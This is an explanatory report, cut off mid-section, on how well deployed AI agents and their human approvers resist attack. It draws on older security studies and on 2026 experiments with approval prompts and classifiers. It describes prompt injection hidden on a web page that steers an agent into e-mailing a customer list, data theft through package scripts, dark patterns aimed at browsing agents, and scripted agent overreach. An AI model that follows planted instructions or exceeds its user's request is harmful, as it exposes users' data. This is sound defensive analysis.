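# Measuring the security of deployed AI systems, including the people who run them

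## What is the difference between theoretical and effective security?

A deployed artificial intelligence (AI) system includes a trained model, the software that connects it to files, e-mail and the web, and the permissions and settings that limit what it may do there. It also includes the people who give it tasks, the people who supervise it, and the procedures both groups follow when something goes wrong. Measuring the system's security means finding out how much protection these parts give together while the system is running, which can be much less than the design suggests. Computer security researchers have studied the same shortfall in cash machines, encrypted e-mail and police radios since the early 1990s. Most of the direct evidence on AI dates only from 2025 and 2026, so the older fields still supply the clearest examples.

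*Theoretical security* is the protection a system would give if every part worked, and everyone configured and used it, as the design assumes. *Effective security* is the protection the system gives against a stated threat as people actually configure, staff and use it. These are working definitions, and the terms are not standard. Many writers say "actual" or "practical" security instead of "effective", or just describe what happens in practice, and the idea is hard to credit to anyone in particular.

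Ross Anderson's *What Is Security Engineering?* (2020) lists six meanings of "system" used in the trade. The narrowest is a single component, such as a smartcard or a cryptographic protocol. Successively wider meanings add the operating system and communications, then applications, then IT staff, then internal users and management, and finally customers and other outsiders. Anderson writes that vendors and evaluators mostly have the narrow meanings in mind, while a business cares about the widest. He thinks that leaving out the people is one of the largest causes of security failure, and he generally uses the widest meaning. In this report, *deployed system* follows his usage and means the model together with its surrounding software, permissions, settings, users, operators and procedures. An *operator* is a person or organisation that configures the system, supervises it or responds when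 it fails. A *user* is someone who gives it tasks.

A mathematical proof that a design is secure does not show that the deployed system is secure. In the *Epilogue* to his textbook on computer security, Paul van Oorschot complains that people, including security researchers, often believe that whatever they have proved about an abstract model must hold for the real system. Even if the logic is flawless, a proof covers only particular properties under particular assumptions. Real attacks often fall outside those assumptions, and usually nobody is responsible for checking that the installed system matches the model.

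### Passwords, where both figures exist

Passwords are the easiest case, because the theoretical figure is a matter of counting. A standard keyboard offers 95 printable characters. If a computer picks eight of them at random there are 95⁸ possible passwords, about 6.6 quadrillion. Engineers write such numbers as powers of two and call the exponent "bits":

8 × log₂(95) ≈ 8 × 6.57 ≈ 52.6 bits

Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. The calculation contains one assumption about people, namely that they choose at random, and they don't.

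For a long time it was unclear which passwords people actually choose. Earlier researchers had mostly run cracking software against stolen password lists, which measures the software as much as the passwords. One team got results a hundred times better than a predecessor's on the same data by picking a better word list. For *The science of guessing* (2012), Joseph Bonneau instead tallied the passwords of 69,301,337 Yahoo! users as they logged in over 48 hours in May 2011, with the company's cooperation. A server scrambled each password with a secret key, and the procedure required the key to be destroyed before any analysis began, so Bonneau could see how many people shared a password without seeing the password itself. From the tally he calculated how well a perfect attacker would do, one who knows exactly which passwords are most popular and tries them in that order.

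To put the result in bits, suppose an attacker may make β guesses on each account and that a share λ of the accounts falls. The passwords are then as good as a random key of length

log₂(β / λ)

Bonneau calls this an effective key-length, a phrase he takes from Boztaş, who had used it for one narrower measure. For an online attacker guessing at a login page that locks after ten tries, the figure was 9.1 bits, which means ten guesses opened 10 / 2^9.1 of the accounts, or about 1.8%. Bonneau rounds this to 10 bits and "around 1%" as a rule of thumb, and the University of Cambridge announced the study with the 1% figure. That figure is a little lower than his data show, since the most popular password alone belonged to 1.08% of users.

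An offline attacker has stolen the file of scrambled passwords and can guess as fast as his hardware allows. Bonneau found that passwords provide 17.6 bits of security against him if he wants a quarter of the accounts and 21.6 if he wants half, so roughly 20. Eight random characters would have provided 52.6 bits. Having 21.6 bits instead of 52.6 makes the attacker's job about two billion times easier. A definition of effective security needs the words "against a stated threat" because the same passwords are worth 9 bits or roughly 20 depending on who is attacking.

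Comparing Yahoo! passwords with eight random characters is slightly unfair, because Yahoo! never asked users for them. Bonneau warns that users faced very few restrictions and that a stricter policy might produce much better passwords. His data include a small natural experiment on this point. One sign-up form had no minimum length, while another required six characters and displayed a gauge of password strength. Six random characters would provide 39.4 bits of security, but people who had registered through the stricter form chose passwords that provided only 21.6 bits against offline attacks, compared with 20.7 for the others. Their passwords were no stronger against online attacks. People who had stored a payment card with the company avoided the very weakest passwords, but their passwords were otherwise no harder to attack offline. Users weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so the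 comparisons can't settle why people choose weak passwords, but laziness about unimportant accounts seems to be an incomplete explanation.

### Where the protection goes

Similar arithmetic applies to bank cards. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities, so a thief with a stolen card and three tries should succeed less than once in 3,000 cards. Yet in the 1980s and early 1990s, British bank customers kept reporting withdrawals they had not made, and the banks kept answering that their systems could not be at fault. According to Anderson's 2015 talk, *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*, 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million. The plaintiffs hired Anderson as an expert, and during 1992 he interviewed former bank employees and criminals, went through victims' statements and searched the literature for every way cash machines had failed.

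Anderson published the results as *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993). Designers had prepared for opponents with the skills of a government signals agency, but such opponents were rare. In a later magazine version, Anderson counted hundreds of documented failures, of which two involved a technically skilled attack. In one, a telephone engineer in Japan recorded card data and PINs from a phone line. In the other, technicians reprogrammed a communications processor to approve every withdrawal at a machine where their accomplices were waiting. The main causes of the disputed withdrawals were program bugs, theft of cards from the post and theft by bank staff, none of which involved breaking the cipher.

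Some individual cases are worse than the totals. One British bank issued credit-card PINs in which the first and last digits had the same sum as the middle two, so that its cash machines could check PINs while disconnected from the central computer. Criminals noticed that a disconnected machine would accept any number that fitted the pattern, such as 4455, and a guess that should have had a one in 3,000 chance of working became nearly certain to succeed. A large London bank wrote the encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, so a thief could change the account number on his own card to somebody else's and withdraw that person's money with his own PIN. When two men stood trial for planning this, an eminent industry expert testified that it was impossible, and they changed their plea to guilty only after a newspaper had demonstrated it.

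Other protection was available, but many banks didn't buy it or had no way to act on its warnings. At least 1,000 American banks processed their own card transactions, but by late 1990 only 300 had bought the tamper-resistant security modules meant to protect their keys. The modules produced a warning if someone seemed to be experimenting with the keys, but the bank's mainframe usually had no software to pass the warning to a person who could act on it.

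Anderson's count of two in several hundred should be treated with caution because it covers only known failures. He worked for one side in a lawsuit, he withheld some material for legal reasons, and a really skilled theft might leave no document behind. The banks' own numbers were no better. A government minister first claimed an error rate of about one transaction in 1.5 million. Under pressure from the litigation, this became one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, then one in 34,000. Anderson's best guess was one in 10,000. A failure rate reported by the organisation responsible for the failures deserves some suspicion, including when that organisation is an AI company.

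Bank staff had professional duties towards the system, whereas e-mail encryption relies on ordinary people to protect themselves. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting and signing e-mail, which they chose because its interface looked good by the standards of normal consumer software. They first stepped through the program themselves to predict where a novice would go wrong, then tested participants in a laboratory. If they had told participants to encrypt a message, they couldn't have found out whether the software would have made them aware that they needed to. Participants also wouldn't treat a secret as they would their own if it wasn't worth anything to them. According to a lecture by Kafura (2009), *Usability Studies*, the participants had to send sensitive information about a political campaign to five other people.

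Only 4 of the 12 participants in the PGP 5.0 test managed to send correctly encrypted mail to their team in the 90 minutes they had, and 3 sent the secret with no encryption at all. Wheeler gives these counts in *PGP User Interface work at CMU*, a message he wrote the day after Whitten presented the results. Half of the participants had a technical background. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 14% to 61%, so "a third" is not a reliable estimate for e-mail encryption in general. Even 61% would be a poor result, given that nobody had broken the cipher. People also had trouble with a newer program, Mailvelope. BuzzFeed News reported on a follow-up test in 2015 in which pairs of people tried to use it to write to each other. Nine pairs failed, and only one of those nine got as far as exchanging the keys they needed.

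Outside the laboratory, trained people with real secrets can also fail to encrypt their communications. In *Why (Special Agent) Johnny (Still) Can't Encrypt*, Clark, Goodspeed and colleagues (2011) studied American federal agents, who use two-way radios built to a standard called P25, which can encrypt speech. Anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up the transmissions and tell whether the speech is encrypted, because certain header fields contain only zeros when it is not. The group listened in several US metropolitan areas over two years. Surveillance teams sent a significant fraction of their supposedly encrypted traffic without encryption, believed that it was encrypted, and often mentioned such things as the names of informants.

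The standard makes this mistake easy. Encryption is optional, a radio with encryption can still transmit without it, and a group can only talk in encrypted mode if all its radios hold the same key. Nobody had to break the encryption to overhear the agents. InfoconDB's *It's 2019 and Special Agent Johnny Still Can't Encrypt* (2019), the announcement of a later talk by the radio researchers, reports that they were still hearing lots of sensitive unencrypted traffic on federal systems eight years after publishing their research.

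The agents made mistakes without noticing, but people in other workplaces get round the rules on purpose. Researchers who spent several years in hospitals and financial firms studying who may open which files repeatedly met staff who evaded the controls because they were conscientious and had a job to finish. One clinician asked the researchers whether they wanted to build a better policeman or to help patients. The password for a locked control room was written on its door because somebody would need to get in during an emergency. At one organisation, administrators rewarded employees for giving up permissions they didn't need. Some gave up as many as half of theirs, and on the day the change took effect they couldn't reach the data they worked with. Permissions also tend to grow because a manager who doesn't know what a new employee needs will copy the permissions of somebody with a similar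 job.

Programmers work around security controls too. Anderson, in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, notes that they often ignore the access controls in common operating systems because it is much simpler to run their code with an administrator's powers. In the First World War, Russian soldiers found their army's better ciphers too hard to use and went back to simple ones, which the Germans read. Workarounds like these are not always misbehaviour, and they can show where a design is flawed. If a rule stops a nurse from treating a patient, it is a bad rule for that ward. But the motive makes no difference to someone measuring security, because either way the written policy does not describe the system the ward is running.

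The people who run a system sometimes make it safer. Anderson mentioned in a 1993 article that the autopilots on Boeing 747s had failed erratically for 22 years, in ways that could start the aircraft rolling. Boeing answered that an autopilot exists to assist the pilots and that a well-trained crew is the first line of safety. The crew supplied protection that the equipment lacked, so a test of the autopilot alone would have made flying look more dangerous than it was. The main reason to measure the whole system, rather than apply a standard discount for human error, is that the size, and occasionally the direction, of people's effect on security is unknown in advance.

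### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medicine makes the same distinction between efficacy and effectiveness. The *efficacy* of a treatment is how well it works in a trial under favourable conditions, where researchers select suitable patients, exclude those with complicating illnesses and remind everyone to take their doses. Its *effectiveness* is how well it works in ordinary practice, where patients forget doses and doctors are rushed. For example, a woman who takes every contraceptive pill on time has a lower chance of pregnancy than the average woman on the pill, because the average includes women who miss pills. Both figures are accurate, and someone deciding what to prescribe will want the one that matches how the patient is likely to take the pill.

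Statisticians running clinical trials usually count each patient under the treatment the trial assigned, even if the patient stopped taking it, because leaving out those who stopped would make the drug look better than it is. Whitten and Tygar similarly counted a participant who never worked out how to encrypt as a failure of the system, rather than excluding the result as improper use. The makers of a security product have a strong incentive to exclude such results.

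Efficacy still matters. A drug that does nothing in a careful trial is unlikely to do better in a busy clinic, and if someone had broken the cipher in the federal radios, perfect discipline among the agents would not have saved the informants. Trials under controlled conditions are also easier to repeat and compare, but they can't measure effectiveness. The 52.6 bits for a random password come from a calculation that involved no people. Whitten and Tygar's experiment falls between this and ordinary use, because it tested real people with an invented secret. Bonneau's tally and the radio study describe ordinary use.

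The comparison with medicine is limited because an attacker, unlike a broken bone, may study the treatment and change plans. Security researchers call such a person an *adaptive attacker*. To demonstrate the problem, Clark and her colleagues turned a $15 toy messaging device for children into a radio jammer that could block encrypted transmissions and let clear ones through. To the agents, the radio would seem to work only when encryption is off, so they would naturally switch it off. A measurement of how often agents transmit in the clear on a normal day would not predict what they do when someone uses the jammer. A figure for effective security therefore needs to include the date and place of the measurement, whether anybody was attacking at the time, and how hard.

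### AI agents and three ways of assessing them

A language model takes in text and produces text. If it does nothing else, the harm it can do depends on what a reader does with its answer. An *agent* is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an agent, whether software or a person carries it out.

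Unlike cash machines, agents read material from strangers, such as web pages, e-mails and shared documents, and a model has no fully reliable way to tell information in that material from instructions. This weakness allows *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in something an AI system will read to divert it from its user's task. Many agents therefore stop before certain steps and show an *approval prompt*, a request for a person to allow or refuse one proposed action.

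Suppose a sales assistant asks an agent to summarise a supplier's web page, and the page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to e-mail the customer list to an outside address. The company has four safeguards against this. The developer trained the model to ignore such instructions, a setting blocks e-mail to outside addresses, the agent must ask for approval before sending any message, and unusual activity triggers an alert. But an operator relaxed the setting after staff complained that they couldn't write to customers. The sales assistant has already clicked "allow" forty times that morning and no longer reads the prompts. The alert goes to someone on holiday. Only the model's training still protects the list, although an accurate description of the system would still include all four safeguards.

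The example is invented, but each failure in it has a precedent in the older studies: permissions expanded because people had work to do, security tasks came second to the main task, and warnings had nobody to receive them. The decline in attention from answering many approval prompts is called *approval fatigue*. Experiments on people are needed to determine whether it is as bad as the example assumes.

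Anderson's list of meanings translates fairly directly to an agent of this kind.

| What "system" takes in | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| A component | The model |
| Plus operating system and communications | The machines it runs on and its connections to tools |
| Plus applications | The finished product, with its permissions and settings |
| Plus IT staff | The people who configure it, watch it and respond to alerts |
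| Plus internal users and management | The employees who give it tasks and the managers who set the rules |
| Plus customers and other outsiders | Everyone else whose text can reach it |

Judging how secure such a system is requires what Anderson calls assurance, an estimate of how likely the system is not to fail in some particular way. People currently make that estimate in three ways, which cover different rows of the table.

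*Testing the model* means sending it attacks and counting how many work. The usual result is an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The attackers may be programs or a *red team*, people whose job is to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it. These tests are easy to repeat and can be used to compare models. They cover the top row, sometimes the top two or three. In the customer list story, they would test the one safeguard that was still working.

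*Checking required measures*, or *compliance assessment*, means verifying that an organisation has put in place and documented the safeguards that a law, standard or contract requires. An auditor does this with a checklist and records the result in a certificate. The check can cover every row of the table, including the staff and the procedures. But the auditor mostly checks whether a measure exists, so the sales office could have passed with an approval prompt that nobody read.

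*Measuring the system in operation* means observing what the deployed system does, with its actual settings and people, or attacking it under realistic conditions and recording how far the attack gets. The radio researchers did this when they listened to live traffic. This is the only approach that measures effective security directly, but it is also the most expensive and intrusive, since it may involve watching or deceiving employees. Its results also go out of date quickly, because an operator can change a permission in an afternoon.

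## How well do people catch an AI agent's dangerous actions?

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026, including the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Fifteen relied at least partly on approval prompts. Sixteen let users set limits beforehand, such as which folders the agent may open, and 14 let users write rules for the agent. None relied entirely on a language model to judge what is safe.

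Wang and colleagues think the user should judge whether an agent's action is acceptable, because only the user knows what they meant. Someone who types "fix this bug" hasn't said whether the agent may change the database to do it. Another model could guess, but even a much better model can't recover information that nobody wrote down. An attacker who can fool the agent with planted instructions may also be able to fool a second model watching it.

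They also argue, less convincingly, that so many companies would hardly have chosen human approval for their products if an automatic check worked better. Approval prompts are easy to build and make the user responsible for whatever follows, so a company might choose them without knowing whether they work. Within four months of the survey, the maker of Claude Code had decided to stop asking most subscribers for approval by default.

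The argument about intent shows that users have information nobody else has, but Wang and colleagues are pessimistic about whether users still apply it after many prompts. A single request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts, and they write that users become "OK-button machines".

### Where a person can fail

*A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Lorrie Cranor, 2008) adapts a model from research on warnings to list the points at which a person can fail to act on a security message. Cranor had browser warnings and password rules in mind, but her list also fits prompts that ask a person to approve an AI agent's action well.

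The person has to notice the message and look at it long enough to read it. People pay less attention to anything they see often, which Cranor calls habituation. The person then has to understand the message and know what to do about it. A prompt asking to run `chmod -R 777 /` is no use to somebody who doesn't know that the command lets every user of the machine change every file. Someone who understands the danger may still lack the motivation to act, because the prompt has interrupted other work and refusing will delay it. Past false alarms reduce that motivation further. The person also has to be able to do what the message asks. If a command's safety depends on a file that the prompt doesn't show, reading the prompt carefully won't help.

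If somebody gets through each of four steps 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, they will stop only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the dangerous actions. People who are fairly reliable at each step can therefore still miss most of the dangerous actions. This calculation is an illustration, not Cranor's formula, since she deliberately leaves the connections between the steps vague and notes that people can skip or repeat them. The list of steps also helps in choosing a remedy. For example, a bright red border may help people notice a prompt, but it won't help them understand what the command does.

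Cranor generally advises designers to take people out of security decisions wherever software can do as well. She suggests revisiting the choice between people and software after measuring how people perform, because an automatic check once rejected as imperfect may look better if people turn out to be worse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and Claude Code, used this argument in August 2026 and published figures to support it.

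### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Claude Code writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. In the experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

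The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands. A safeguard's *catch rate* is the share of dangerous actions it blocks, and its *miss rate* is the share it lets through. The testers' catch rate was 13.6% and their miss rate was 86.4%. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, which uses a classifier instead of the user to review each action. The classifier is a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, and it blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had blocked.

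Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence so far of approval fatigue with AI agents. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to swap in the dangerous command. If the choice wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start.

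Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, before they had much time to get tired. Another failure on Cranor's list must have been involved, but the experiment can't show whether the testers didn't read the commands, didn't understand them or didn't care.

Because there were so many testers, sampling error is small. The 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is roughly 12% to 16%. It is less clear whether the testers resemble real users and whether the comparison with the classifier is fair.

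Anthropic was justifying a product change when it published the study. It was announcing that auto mode would become the default on most of its subscription plans, and in the same announcement it advertised that business customers who use auto mode deliver about 25% more code changes. The company also decided what to measure and what to publish. The numbers may still be accurate, and the four counts are consistent with one another, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic chose the dangerous commands or how many different ones there were. If the commands resembled the examples Anthropic had in mind when it built the classifier, the classifier had an advantage.

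The testers had nothing to lose, since the code was not theirs, and a tester who assumes that the environment is disposable has a decent reason to click through. Whitten and Tygar had the same problem when they tested e-mail encryption with an invented secret. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated should be more careful than usual, and a programmer with a deadline has distractions that the testers may not have had. The lack of a stake is probably the larger effect, in which case 13.6% is too low for people guarding their own work, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. The testers' background is also unclear, which matters because someone who isn't a programmer may not know what a command does. Anthropic's text calls them "professional testers", but its chart caption calls them "paid developers". Willison (2026) reproduces the caption in a blog post also called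 *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

The most serious omission is that Anthropic doesn't report what share of harmless actions the testers or the classifier in the experiment blocked. A catch rate means little without this share, because a safeguard that blocks everything catches 100% of dangerous actions.

Willison, a programmer who has written a lot about agent security, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims. He also describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop, in which the agent follows a software package's instructions to run a download command before testing the code, and the downloaded program steals data. A human reviewer would have trouble catching this attack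 too, because the command looks ordinary.

### What real users do with the prompts

Anthropic also published data on its customers, who do have a stake in the code. They accept 97% of approval prompts. This rate can't by itself show that people have stopped reading, because, as Anthropic concedes, most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who never makes a mistake will approve 99.9% of commands.

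Users' settings are better evidence, because they show people removing the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Sixty-two percent of all users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

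Some of these rules allow much more than they appear to. According to Anthropic, 5% of users have rules that allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules that allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. (It's unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules.) These users don't see a prompt for actions their rules allow, so the prompt can't help them catch dangerous ones. An experiment that shows every tester the prompt leaves these users out.

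Independent researchers have found similar habits in a survey. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approve seven types of action without looking closely. For at least one type, 64% said they often did. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

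Developers who said they check most or all of the code an agent writes were hardly better than other developers at reviewing its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the finished code would not reveal that an agent had run a command to copy a password file, because the command leaves no trace there.

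Awareness of the danger wasn't associated with more care either. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions, and the gap remained. Developers working on systems whose failure could hurt somebody also reported approving more freely, for six of the seven types of action. The survey relies on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing hurried, duplicate and suspicious ones. Still, the results suggest that an awareness course may not solve the problem.

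### Harm in flagged sessions

To measure harm rather than habits or settings, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a fully reversible change to local files, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live business database, and 10 meant irreversible damage to a whole company. Harm graded 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

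Unlike the experiment, this comparison involved real users with real code, but it is much weaker than it looks. Both percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the software flags as well as on how many are harmful. Suppose serious harm occurs in six of 10,000 sessions in each mode. If the software flags 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares will be 6% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally safe. The actual flagging rates may not differ, but Anthropic would have to publish the rate of harm across all sessions, flagged or not, to rule out this explanation.

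Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. Users who follow this advice use manual approval for the work in which serious harm is possible, which makes manual approval look more dangerous than it is. Grading by a model adds another source of error, particularly in judging what a user asked for. The session data are consistent with auto mode being safer, but most of the evidence for that comes from the experiment.

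### People who are looking for danger

Players of a browser game did far better than Anthropic's testers. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from over 40,000 plays. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some are malicious. The average player caught about 66% of the threats.

How often players missed a dangerous command depended heavily on its type. They missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to erase the whole disk, but 35% of those that went beyond the task to read stored passwords and keys. The command they missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. It looks like routine maintenance, but it runs whatever instructions the project has stored under the name "analyze", and in the game those instructions sent data to an outside address. Players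 could see the instructions in the log just above the prompt. The game had three commands like this, which run instructions stored elsewhere, and players missed them 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

Unlike Anthropic's study, the game also measured false alarms, which were common. In 45% of cases, players blocked a harmless command that deletes old build files, and in 59% they blocked a harmless command that points the project at a company's internal software store. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

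The author says this is a game, not an academic study. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than anyone meets at work, and the time limit was artificial. The players were volunteers, some from a programmers' forum. They missed a larger share of threats towards the end of a game, possibly because they were tired or were hurrying to score before time ran out.

People outside the software industry reached a similar rate in a more careful experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to allow or deny every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

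| Test | People | Unwanted actions shown | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Browser game | Over 40,000 plays | About 34% of commands | About 66% |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 34 | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |

The tests differ in many ways, including how serious the harm is (a needless lounge pass versus a wiped disk), so the table can't isolate the cause of the large gap. The most likely explanation is still that people's expectations differed. Someone who knows that a third of the commands are hostile will look at every one, whereas Anthropic's testers had no particular reason to think that any were.

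Ordinary work is much more like their situation. Suppose again that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A player who blocks a fifth of the safe commands, among the better performances in the game, will block about 200 safe commands for every dangerous one that appears. Few people could work like this for long, and most would soon start approving more. In the medical terms used earlier, 66% is closer to efficacy than to effectiveness, so it would be a mistake to expect it in ordinary work.

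### Watching an agent on a manipulative web page

*Dark patterns* are a subtler danger to web-browsing agents than hostile commands. These are designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Examples include a box already ticked to share their data and an extra item slipped into a shopping basket. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 imitation websites, each with one dark pattern. They had 22 people do eight tasks alone and watch recordings of OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, doing another eight. Viewers could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task to show disagreement.

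People avoided ten of the 16 tricks more often when watching the agent, Operator, than when working alone. They did equally well on four, which everybody avoided either way, and worse on two. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but this must include the four ties. On average across the tricks, people working alone avoided them 72% of the time, and people watching Operator avoided them 85% of the time. Only about 11 people did each task in each way, so the result for any single trick could change if one or two people had acted differently.

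This comparison is between supervised Operator and people working alone, so it doesn't show that human supervision made the agent safer. In an earlier phase, Tang and colleagues had tested Operator without a supervisor. It avoided eleven of the tricks and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. The viewers did worst on those five, where a person was most needed, so much of the good overall result may be due to Operator. Their average avoidance rate on the five was 54%, which is still better than the 33% that people managed alone.

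The viewers often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, rather than because they had spotted the trick. This caution protected them, but they were less aware of what was on the page. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling, in which people follow what the agent is doing and stop looking at everything else. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." An attacker who knew this would try to make the agent's behaviour look normal.

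### Which designs seem to help?

Reviewing an agent's whole plan in advance looks more promising than approving its actions one by one. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they do read the plans. A plan comes up for review only once, doesn't interrupt any work, and concerns the goal the user cares about.

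Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so rejections don't show how often users catch dangerous actions. Anthropic doesn't report testing whether users notice a dangerous step planted in a plan. An earlier study by He and colleagues found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust an agent appropriately. Plan review also comes too early to stop a prompt injection, since the agent usually reads the hostile text after the user approves the plan.

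Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that besides overseeing an agent's plans, developers set limits beforehand, watch the agent as it works and review the results afterwards. Some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Research on the later stages suggests that giving people more information, or presenting it more clearly, doesn't reliably help them find mistakes.

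Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to design a better record of what an agent had done. Their final version set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers don't consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident than before that the agent was right. The final study had 12 participants, so all three figures are rough.

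The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, though their success at finding defects varied a lot. Both studies concern mistakes in an agent's work rather than dangerous commands, but they suggest that supervisors' activity and confidence are poor measures of how well they supervise.

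Showing people fewer prompts should reduce fatigue. In Yan's experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions for a second group, which left them ten prompts, including all seven for overreach. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the 59.6% blocked by participants who answered all 18 prompts. However, participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions, so there was little fatigue to reduce, and the result is almost no evidence of how people would do over a working day with hundreds of prompts.

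Yan's third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. It blocked 39.6% of the overreach, the lowest share of any group. The adjusted gap between this group and the people who approved everything by hand was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Yan assigned some participants to this group late and non-randomly, but the gap was similar without them.

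The rules failed because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. The "never" rules blocked everything they covered, including 11 actions that the task required. No task required reading private data, so a "never" rule for it would have blocked nothing necessary, yet only 10 of 35 participants chose one. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, including those with the weakest protection.

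Showing people exactly what will change may also help. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show a file's old and new lines together, were less likely to let through four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. But careful people probably both inspect diffs and stop dangerous actions, so this doesn't prove that showing diffs to careless people would change anything.

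There is no good evidence that any of these designs helps people catch many more dangerous actions. The most reliable option in the experiments was a firm block on actions the user never wants, which works even when the user isn't paying attention. Anthropic's advice to review only high-stakes changes by hand assumes that people will be more alert if they are prompted rarely. This is plausible given how testers performed after 50 prompts, but even near the start they caught only about 17% of dangerous actions.

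## How do the parts add up to a figure for the whole system?

The experiments on approval prompts measured one safeguard at a time, on commands that researchers chose. To estimate what a deployed system stops, we also need to know how often the safeguard is running when a dangerous action occurs, and what the other safeguards do with the actions it misses. Combining these figures takes only simple arithmetic, and most of the errors come from unstated assumptions.

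### Deciding what to count

A figure for effective security is the answer to a particular question, so it helps to write the question out. For the sales office with the customer list, it might be "What share of attempts by an outsider who can plant text on a supplier's web page would get the list out in June, with the settings and staff the office actually had?" This specifies the threat, the setting and the period. It also determines the system boundary, because anything that could change the answer belongs inside, including the sales assistant who clicks "allow" and the colleague who should be reading alerts but is on holiday.

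Planners at nuclear sites write a *design-basis threat*, an approved description of the attackers that the site must be able to defeat. According to *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), course material from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, every such description includes an insider, because an employee's knowledge, access and authority can get them past some of the protection. The course also teaches planners to repeat the evaluation regularly, for example every year, because the system and the requirements change.

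### One safeguard

The protection that a single safeguard gives is the product of three shares:

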